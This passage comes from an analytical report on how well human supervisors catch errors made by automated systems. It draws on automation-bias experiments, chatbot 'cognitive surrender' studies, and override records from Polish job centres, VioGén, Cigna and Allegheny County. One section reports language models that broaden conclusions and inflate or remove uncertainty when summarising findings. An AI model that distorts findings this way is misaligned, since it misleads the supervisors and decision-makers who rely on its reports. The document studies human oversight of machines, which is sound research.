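|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

A computer that carried out its own instructions would have scored 88 out of 100, so the students supervising it added less than one correct response per 100. They corrected between five and six of its 12 failures, but went wrong on five of the 88 events where it had given them the right answer.

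### A second crew member and personal accountability

Skitka then tested whether a second person helps. She had 144 students do a shorter version of the task, 48 of them alone and the others in 48 pairs. In each pair, a pilot handled the controls and a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events that the aid had not announced and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), likewise reports that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss such events.

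If two people each independently miss 31 per cent of the events (1.85 out of six), a pair should miss about 10 per cent, or 0.6 events. The pairs missed far more than that. Each partner may have relied on the other, as Aghion and Tirole's model of several equal owners predicts, or both may have relied on the aid. The result doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The result is discouraging for organisations that add signatures to an approval chain. Both students could see accurate gauges, while several approvers reading one summary have nothing equivalent to check. But the co-pilots also had sums to do, and they sat beside the pilots instead of reviewing finished decisions afterwards. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from adding a second person. It also didn't test giving that person a separate source of information.

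Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave professional pilots flight scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did either. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they looked through the data afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more responsible. An organisation that puts an officer's name on every approval can't be sure that the officer will feel accountable.

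The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been present. A person who approves a machine's advice may therefore sincerely believe she looked at the evidence and be wrong, as several of the *Vincennes* crew were about the altitude.

### Experience and lost practice

Experts do better than novices in some of these tests, but wrong advice can still mislead them. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The less experienced ones were more likely to follow the computer. All of the radiologists had the images in front of them, although an inexperienced reader can get less out of an image.

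Among pilots, however, Mosier and others found that errors of omission were more common in the experienced. Experience is therefore a poor guide to whether a supervisor will notice an error. The difference from radiologists may arise because a radiologist's experience consists largely of judging images, while a pilot's includes thousands of hours in which the absence of an alert meant that nothing was wrong.

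None of these experiments lasted long enough to test Bainbridge's claim that supervisors lose their skills, which requires following people at work. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, cite a study from several medical centres in which doctors who had grown used to AI during colonoscopies became worse at finding abnormalities without it. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period may have caused the decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper collects other people's findings, few of which come from testing supervisors before and after years of supervising.

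### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, studied people using a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny *cognitive surrender*. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator.

Their participants answered seven questions, each designed to bring a wrong answer to mind at once. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could choose to consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

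Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

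The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the harm. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong, so many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a fairer measure, though it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot, because it includes questions on which nobody did.

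Whether all of this was surrender is also debatable. Shaw and Nave count a person as having surrendered if she consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, which would include someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The questions contained everything needed to solve them, but a person who cannot do the reasoning is closer to Bainbridge's operator with the impossible task than to one who isn't paying attention. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers, which suggests that ability explains part of the result. It is probably not the whole explanation, because participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers.

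In another experiment, the researchers paid some participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others. They still got only 45.5 per cent of the questions right when the chatbot was wrong, while participants with the same payments and feedback got 64.2 per cent right when they answered without the chatbot. Few supervisors get feedback this quickly. The customs officer might not learn of a wrongful seizure for weeks, if at all.

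Advice may also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate. A supervisor who would otherwise have asked for more information may instead give the machine's answer as their own.

### Thirty seconds per question

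The disputes over targeting in Gaza and Iran did not settle how much worse people check when they have to hurry. In a second experiment that bears on this question, Shaw and Nave gave 228 participants 30 seconds per question and gave 257 others no time limit. All participants could use the chatbot on every question but one.

The time limit did not make people more willing to follow bad advice. Those who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 per cent of its wrong answers with the limit and 74.6 per cent with no limit. They also followed fewer of its right answers with the limit, 67.4 per cent compared with 80.3 per cent. Accuracy fell from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on questions where the chatbot was available, partly because the researchers counted unfinished questions as wrong. On the question where it was unavailable, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent.

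Gupta (2026) cites a more dramatic version of the result in the debate about military AI. In *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion piece in Stanford's student newspaper, Gupta writes that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of surrendering to a faulty AI instead of overriding it. That figure is in the paper, but it comes from an analysis that pools all the experiments and compares following a wrong answer with successfully correcting it.

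In the pooled data, time pressure roughly tripled the odds that people followed the chatbot's wrong answer rather than correcting it, from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1, although the share who followed it rose only from about 76 to 80 per cent. The odds rose mainly because successful corrections fell from roughly 18 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers to 6 per cent. Cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer but then gave another wrong one rose from about 6 to 14 per cent. The estimated increase in the odds is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true increase could be close to nothing or nearly tenfold.

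People in a hurry were therefore about as suspicious as before, but less able to work out the right answer. Someone with 30 seconds cannot use a check that takes a minute, even if the information it requires is on her screen. Officers who approve targets have one advantage over these participants, who had to supply a correct number, because an officer who suspects a mistake can refuse without knowing what the building really is.

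### When a reviewer spoils a right answer

So far the danger has mostly been that people accept wrong advice, but they can also reject advice that is right. Let *a* be the share of a machine's answers that are right, *d* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that she spoils. After her review, the share of right answers is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*d* − *as*.

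A reviewer improves on the machine only if (1 − *a*)*d* is greater than *as*, where *a* is the share of the machine's answers that are right, *d* is the share of wrong answers she corrects and *s* is the share of right answers she spoils. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If she spoils 3 per cent of the right answers, she has to correct more than 57 per cent of the wrong ones. For Skitka's students, *a* was 0.88, *d* was about 0.47 and *s* was about 0.056, so their gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

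Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, reviewed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

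On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, a person and a machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did somewhat better than either alone (*g* = 0.19), although the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Approving or refusing a recommendation is a choice from a fixed set, so supervision falls in the first group.

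Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people did better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one earlier study, which used the same interface for both and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds from photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent.

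Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Another reading is that the photographs gave people usable evidence and the hotel reviews gave them very little. A person can compare a bird's beak with what she knows about birds, but an invented review of a hotel she has never visited may read like a real one. On this reading, the hotel task is one of the few in this literature close to the customs officer's position, and accuracy on it was four percentage points lower when people checked the machine's advice than when the machine worked alone.

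These averages are not enough to justify removing the reviewer wherever the machine is better, because all errors count equally in them, while supervision often exists to prevent a few terrible ones. A reviewer who lowered the accuracy of a target list from 95 to 94 per cent but reliably removed every school would be well worth having. The meta-analysis doesn't establish whether people are better at catching the worst errors than the trivial ones. Where the law forbids a machine to decide alone, it is more relevant to compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, and those with the advice did better.

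The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the data end in mid-2023. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so they probably outperform people on more tasks now. If the pattern has held, human review now makes the final answer worse on average in more cases than it used to. Vaccaro and colleagues think it might help to give the machine only the parts of a task it is clearly better at. Only three of the experiments tried this, too few to tell whether it works.

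### Short tasks, volunteers and low stakes

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the cognitive surrender findings as important for anyone who manages people. Shaw and Nave are more cautious in their paper, noting that they used one kind of puzzle and a single session. Their participants had no training in supervising the chatbot and could lose at most a small bonus. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and their mistakes in the simulator could not kill anyone.

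The pilots and radiologists made the same kinds of errors as the students, so the problem is not limited to volunteers. But the percentages from these experiments don't show how often a customs officer or a targeting staff would fail, because their circumstances differ. Real responsibility might make supervisors more careful, and the experiment with payments and feedback gives some support for that. Professionals also know more about their field than students do. But they work for hours, while a flight in Skitka's first experiment lasted eight minutes, with a break halfway through the session. They may also have superiors who dislike delays, while a volunteer can reject every answer without displeasing a superior.

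The machines in the experiments were also much less reliable than many that people supervise at work. The chatbot was wrong about half the time and Skitka's aid failed on 12 events in 100, so participants had frequent reminders to be careful. Bainbridge's argument implies that people will be least attentive when failures are rare, which is hard to test in a laboratory. To see how someone handles ten errors by a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, an experimenter would need that person to review about 10,000 recommendations, which would take more than 83 hours at 30 seconds each.

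## Experiments on what is lost when findings are passed on and summarised

Skitka's students and Dratsch's radiologists could look at the gauges or images themselves. Psychologists study people who get information second-hand by using *transmission chains*, a controlled version of the children's game of telephone. One person reads a text and retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researchers have the original, so they can measure how much of it remains after each retelling.

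### Chains of people

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. When his British participants retold a Native American folk tale, it lost detail and gradually came to fit their own ideas of how a story should go.

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) applied the method to news of a possible danger. The first person in each of 15 chains read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person then discussed triclosan with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information.

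In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second repeated 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end, and a listener could not have distinguished these two from information in the articles.

Across all the chains, losses were heaviest at the start. After the first two positions, each piece of information had about a 20 per cent chance of being lost at every step. This happens to match the loss per handover in the earlier illustration of Williamson's formula, but officials who write reports and keep files may lose information at a very different rate from strangers talking about a chemical.

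Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. On the curves that Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, negative statements had fallen to about 24 per cent of their starting number by the tenth position in the chain, and positive ones to about 11 per cent. Listeners' opinions moved towards the tone of what they heard, so someone late in a chain could become more worried about triclosan while hearing fewer of the facts she needed to judge whether the worry was justified.

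Shiri Melumad, Robert Meyer and Yoon Duk Kim found that news stories lost facts and became more opinionated and negative as people retold them, according to the American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022). Penn Today reports that the research had 11,000 participants.

But people don't always amplify alarms. In a network game described in *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain ‘Danger’ in network experiments*, players could tell each other that they were safe or in danger, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. A follow-up, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, found that false reassurances spread further only in the first round, after which warnings did better. Players could learn from one round to the next, but an organisation may face a given kind of disaster only once, so its warnings may not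 outlast its reassurances, as happened with the doubts about *Columbia* at NASA.

### Shortening a text and copying a copy

A report can lose information because somebody shortened it, or because each writer worked from the previous writer's version. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, separated these causes. They had online workers shorten 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each about 2,000 characters, to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and 64. Each worker in a chain saw only the previous summary. Other workers wrote summaries of the same lengths from the original abstracts, so any difference between the two groups came from the chain.

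For a given length, summaries from the chains stated the abstract's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often. The chains also distorted the conclusion more than any other part, although it is the part a decision-maker needs most.

The workers' medical knowledge affected how much information they passed on when they read the original, but not when they read somebody else's summary. An organisation that puts its best expert at the end of a chain may therefore benefit little from her expertise. Summaries that kept more of the original's key phrases distorted its meaning less, so a clumsy summary full of quotations may be safer than an elegant paraphrase.

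### Language models that overgeneralise

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three ways a conclusion can become broader. A result about a study's participants may become a claim about a whole category of people, a past-tense result may move into the present tense, or a description may become a recommendation.

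One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. A doctor who read only the summary would not know that the result covered just 26 weeks.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 had a broad conclusion. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries had one, and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did. Newer models tended to do worse, though the summaries from the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

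The researchers also compared machine summaries of 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the machine summaries (an odds ratio of 4.85). The difference in frequency is smaller than that. If 40 per cent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, the same odds ratio would give about 76 per cent for the machines. The comparison left out the Claude models, and experts writing for other experts set a high standard. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that press officers might exaggerate more.

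These percentages measure how often the wording became broader, not how often the change would mislead anyone. Saying that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats, when the original said "did not", counts as much as calling a drug safe.

Models may also shift the emphasis of a text. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested four older models on product reviews and news interviews. On average, the models changed the overall tone, for example from neutral to negative, in about 22 per cent of cases. Their summaries also resembled the beginning of a text slightly more than the middle or the end, so caveats left to the last paragraph may be more likely to be lost.

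### A hundred rounds of translation

Machines increasingly summarise or translate what other machines have written. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied this by having language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by round 100 a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock.

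Texts changed slowly when they were translated through French, German or Dutch, and much faster through Thai. They changed fastest when the translations involved several languages and two models. After ten rounds through four languages (50 translations), only about 5 per cent of the individual claims still matched the original.

Alternating between two models did not cancel out their errors. With French, the pair did worse than either model alone. With Thai, it did better than the weaker model but worse than the stronger one.

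These models were small, and hardly any organisation translates a report 100 times, so the experiment is more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting how much a real report would change.

### From "may" to "is"

A rewrite can keep every fact and still change how sure the reader feels. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model's paraphrase of a radiology report, which presented lung disease as the explanation for what the scan showed when the original report had described it as one possible explanation.

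In one experiment, five language models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, the models changed its degree of certainty in between 37.5 and 64 per cent of rewrites. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

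When asked to report a finding as newspapers do, the models changed its certainty in 44 to 75 per cent of cases. Journalists did so in about 24 per cent of their sentences about the same findings. The comparison is rough, because the journalists had different information and aims.

Belem and colleagues also had each model rewrite its own output five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With radiology reports, the changes kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the sentences after one rewrite and 40 per cent after five. The radiology reports contained about three times as many expressions of doubt per word as the scientific findings, so the models had more to remove.

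Larger models had the same problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the certainty of 46 to 70 per cent of the findings they rewrote as news. But GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, which could lead a supervisor to dismiss a sound warning.

Some of these changes are subtle enough for readers to miss. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two sentences sounded more certain, they agreed only weakly. The model used as the judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable tool for measuring how certain a sentence sounds, although that quality is rather vague.

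Telling a model to be careful does not reliably help. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, whereas Mohamed and colleagues found that strict instructions preserved more of the original. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one of them to keep the original's degree of certainty, and the share of news rewrites that changed it fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, so an average would show little change even though four in ten rewrites were still wrong. These results may be compatible, because a request to avoid inaccuracies is vague, while the more successful instructions specified what the model should leave unchanged.

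The evidence conflicts more clearly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. Low settings reduced errors in experiments by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Mohamed and colleagues, but in the 2026 tests the lowest setting made changes in certainty more common.

### One finding through three rewrites

Small changes add up, as an invented example shows. The port from the earlier example is testing an automatic gas detector for its chemical store, and its director has to decide whether she still needs night patrols. She sees only the last version of the test result.

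| Version | Text | Question it no longer prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's note | "In a four-week test this summer, the detector found 18 of the 20 leaks we staged, all of them ammonia. It may do worse in cold weather." | |
| First rewrite | "In a summer test, the detector found 90 per cent of leaks, though it may do worse in cold weather." | Can it detect gases other than ammonia? |
| Second rewrite | "Testing shows that the detector finds 90 per cent of leaks." | Will it work in winter? |
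| Third rewrite | "The detector finds leaks reliably." | What happens when it misses one? |

The director can ask any question, and if she knew gas detectors well she might ask all three. But only the engineer's note would give a non-specialist a reason to ask about other gases.

Each rewriter could defend their change. Replacing "18 of the 20" with "90 per cent" is correct arithmetic, but it leaves out how small the test was. With 18 successes in 20 attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 per cent. The second rewriter used the present tense and removed one cautious clause, and the third replaced a number with a judgement.

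If the director now cancels the patrols, she is relying on a judgment that nobody in the chain made. The engineer never said that the detector was good enough to replace people, and the last person to rewrite the finding may not have known that anyone was considering that.

### The case for summaries

Reading everything is often impossible, so a summary should also be compared with what the reader could get through in the same time without it. Suppose the director has one hour and 40 reports, one of which describes a serious problem. A full report takes her 15 minutes to read and a summary takes 90 seconds. If she reads four full reports at random, she has a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If she reads all 40 summaries, and half of all summarisers would have left the problem out, her chance is 50 per cent. Reading full reports would be better only if summarisers left out such problems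 more than nine times in ten.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that when an intermediate summary in a chain was good, later ones were less distorted than summaries written directly from the abstract. The intermediate summary had already separated the essential points from the rest.

Faithful summaries are also possible. The experts' summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch* were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. When Belem and colleagues tested models on whole documents, the models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences in radiology reports, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of claims in academic abstracts. However, the researchers had not fully validated their measure for long texts.

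*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) notes that several studies found machine summaries more popular than human ones and less likely to contain invented facts. It adds that some of the evidence comes from language models acting as judges, which may favour their own kind of writing. Popularity is also a doubtful test because readers may like a summary for its clarity and confidence when it sounds confident only because it omits a caveat. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models learned to overgeneralise because human raters preferred confident answers during training, but they did not test this.

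Drawing a conclusion from a whole body of research is harder than condensing one report. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested seven recent models on the questions behind 185 medical reviews. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411, where 1 would mean stating all the right facts and no wrong ones. The best score when the benchmark first appeared was 0.337. A director who asks a model for an overall conclusion from 40 reports therefore takes a bigger risk than one who asks for a summary of each.

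### From a changed text to a changed decision

A missing caveat does harm only if the reader would have acted differently with it. The experiments closest to this question compare people who see an AI summary with people who don't. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), everyone saw a page of mock search results, and some also saw an AI summary of them. The summary influenced people's attitudes, although it drew only on the headlines and extracts on the page and so added no information. Reading times did not differ significantly.

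*First Impressions* (2026) compares the influence of AI summaries with that of the product reviews they summarise, including when the two conflict, and varies which one people see first. Both experiments concern opinions and intentions, such as whether someone wants to buy a product, whereas a supervisor's decision can turn out to be wrong.

Confident wording probably strengthens this influence. Belem and colleagues cite recent studies in which more confident answers from a model changed readers' beliefs more and led them to rely too much on the model. A reader of the third rewrite about the gas detector is therefore likely to trust it more than she would have trusted the engineer's note, even though she knows less about the test.

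There is less evidence on the effect of official appearance. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* reports a health-consultation experiment in which participants perceived less risk when the AI was presented as a professional model than when it was presented as a general-purpose one. Whether media coverage stressed risks or benefits had a much larger effect. A label on a tool is also different from the layout of a document. It is plausible that the standard format of the report on the Chinese ship led officials to trust it, but this is still an inference.

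The evidence is strongest for the early steps in the argument. Experiments have shown directly that people lose facts when they pass on a story, that copying a copy does extra damage, that many language models change the scope or certainty of what they rewrite, and that a summary can shift opinions without adding information. The claim that supervisors therefore approve more of a machine's errors is an inference from these results. To test it, researchers could give some supervisors the original findings and others the third rewrite, plant the same errors in both, and compare detection rates. It is also uncertain whether machines are worse at passing on findings than the staff they replace. Belem and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to measure how certainty changes when a chain of people does the same rewriting task.

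## Override records and legal tests in public services, insurance and credit

Volunteers in an experiment review a few dozen recommendations in one session, whereas job centres, police forces and insurers handle hundreds of thousands under real workloads. Software in these organisations often records every case in which an employee changed the machine's result. An override rate is easy to calculate from these records, but they seldom contain enough information to calculate a detection rate.

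### What an override rate can rule out

As in the port example, reviewers who override 1 per cent of recommendations when 1 per cent are wrong may have caught every error or none. The override rate is more informative when overrides are much rarer than errors, because reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of recommendations they override. If *r* is the override rate and *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the detection rate is at most *r*/*p*, or 100 per cent if *r* is larger than *p*. The table applies this to an override rate of 1 per cent.

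| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 5% |

If an organisation attributes its low override rate to the machine's accuracy, it needs separate evidence of that accuracy. A high override rate doesn't by itself prove that supervision works either, since reviewers may be replacing correct decisions with wrong ones.

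### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, which determined the help that person could apply for. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the program added up points for the answers to 24 questions, from 0 to 8 for each. A higher total was supposed to mean that the person was harder to employ. People with more than 22 points and up to 59 went into the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of help. Those with more than 59 went into the third, which in practice gave access to very little. Clerks collected most of the answers in an interview.

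Niklas explains in *Profiling the unemployed* that the designers intended the program only to advise the clerk, who made the final decision. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics indicating that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. If at least 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected fewer than a fifth of them.

The clerks were better placed than the customs officer because they had just spoken to the person they were classifying. AlgorithmWatch reports that most clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if anyone later questioned a decision. A clerk who accepted the computer's result had less to fear because she could say the decision was the computer's. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, argues that earlier research on oversight concentrated on the limits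 of human thinking and neglected circumstances like these. It groups the influences on Polish clerks into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training clerks to recognise automation bias would not have given them more time or more forgiving supervisors.

The clerks accepted the program's results in 99 cases out of 100, but evidently not because they trusted it. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, although GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) gives this as the share of staff.

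The low override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. GISWatch adds that some clerks adjusted a profile to suit what the unemployed person wanted. One question asked about the main obstacle to returning to work, and the clerk chose whichever of 22 fixed answers seemed closest to what the person had said. Choosing a different answer could change the total, but the statistics would still show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result.

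It is also hard to define a wrong profile. The program gave every woman one extra point. A man whose answers added up to 59 went into the second profile, while a woman who gave the same answers had 60 points and went into the third. Because the program had worked as its designers intended, a clerk who moved her to the second profile would have been correcting a policy, and a detection rate that counted only malfunctions would not have included her case.

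Other institutions ended the scheme. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that its profiling was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the scheme could use, and the government then abolished it.

### VioGén: scores that police officers can only raise

When a woman in Spain reports a man for violence, usually her partner or former partner, a system called VioGén estimates the risk that he will attack her again. The interior ministry has run the system since 2007. A police officer interviews the woman and answers a fixed list of questions. The program then assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme, which guides how much protection she gets. The officer may raise the level but not lower it. In 2022 the Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported that officers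 kept the program's level in about 95 per cent of cases.

This rule makes the override rate hard to compare with Poland's. Officers can correct an underestimate of the danger but not an overestimate, even if they notice it. The restriction is sensible, because an unnecessary patrol wastes police time, while failing to send one may lead to a death. The ceiling from the table therefore applies only to underestimates. If the program underestimated the danger in 10 per cent of cases, officers who raised 5 per cent of the levels caught at most half of these.

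Spanish and foreign journalists have investigated cases in which men killed women whom VioGén had rated low risk. Each death is a reason to examine what the officer knew, but together they do not show that the risk levels are badly calculated. Suppose the program rates 9,000 women low risk and 1,000 high risk, and men kill 1 in 1,000 of the first group and 5 in 1,000 of the second. Nine women rated low risk and five rated high risk would die, even though the program correctly identified a group in five times as much danger.

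When an officer raises the program's risk level and no attack follows, the officer may have been right and the extra protection prevented an attack, or there may never have been a danger. A log of overrides and later attacks would look the same in both cases. Investigators could learn more by asking experts to reassess a sample of interviews without showing them the program's level.

### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

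In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims. A program called PxDx checked whether a test or procedure was on the list that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

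Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, without artificial intelligence, meant to speed up payment for common, fairly cheap tests. The company also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it, and that doctors and patients could appeal or resubmit a claim.

Cigna's reply answers the accusation that a machine was refusing people treatment, though a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. Cigna does not explain how a doctor could judge a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The doctor has to open the file if the decision requires medical judgment. If the codes alone settle whether a claim is payable, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could state that a program denies these claims.

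Review times have an advantage over override rates because they limit how much checking can have taken place, however accurate the machine is. An average review time can still mislead by hiding differences between cases. If doctors spent two minutes on one denied claim in every 100 and no time on the other 99, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. Even then, 99 per cent of the denials would have gone out without any medical review.

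### Allegheny County's call workers

The strongest evidence that reviewers on the job can catch a machine's errors comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It uses two statistical models, one to estimate the probability that the authorities will later remove a child from home and the other to estimate the probability of another report. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives to any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

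A natural experiment then arose when some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zero, so that it calculated scores from incomplete information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, leaving out cases in which the workers had no choice, such as reports of sexual abuse, which the law required them to pass on for investigation.

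The call workers treated reports with similar displayed scores differently, which they would not have done if they had followed the tool blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

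The workers had taken some account of the tool. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58 per cent of the reports that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71 per cent. The overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 per cent, so they had shifted their attention towards the cases the tool rated as dangerous.

Later decisions by other staff support the call workers' judgment. After each investigation, a social worker who had visited the family decided whether to provide services. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, families whose displayed score was too low received services more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent for the others. The call workers therefore seem to have picked out families who needed help, rather than agreeing with the recalculated score by chance.

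Workers were worse at spotting overestimated risk. They left 34 per cent of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory uninvestigated, compared with 43 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference is in the right direction, but most of the mistakenly labelled reports were still investigated. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparably clear sign that workers noticed overestimates. One possible reason is that a caller can describe something alarming that the score does not reflect, but can hardly prove that a child is safe.

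### What the call workers had besides the score

Besides seeing the score, the call workers had heard the caller and could open the county's records on the family, which contained hundreds of items. The fault affected how the score was calculated but not the records, so a worker who looked up a family's history saw the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues also stress that the workers had time to read these records and had learned to make such decisions before the tool existed, but leave open whether people who start the job with the tool already in place would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

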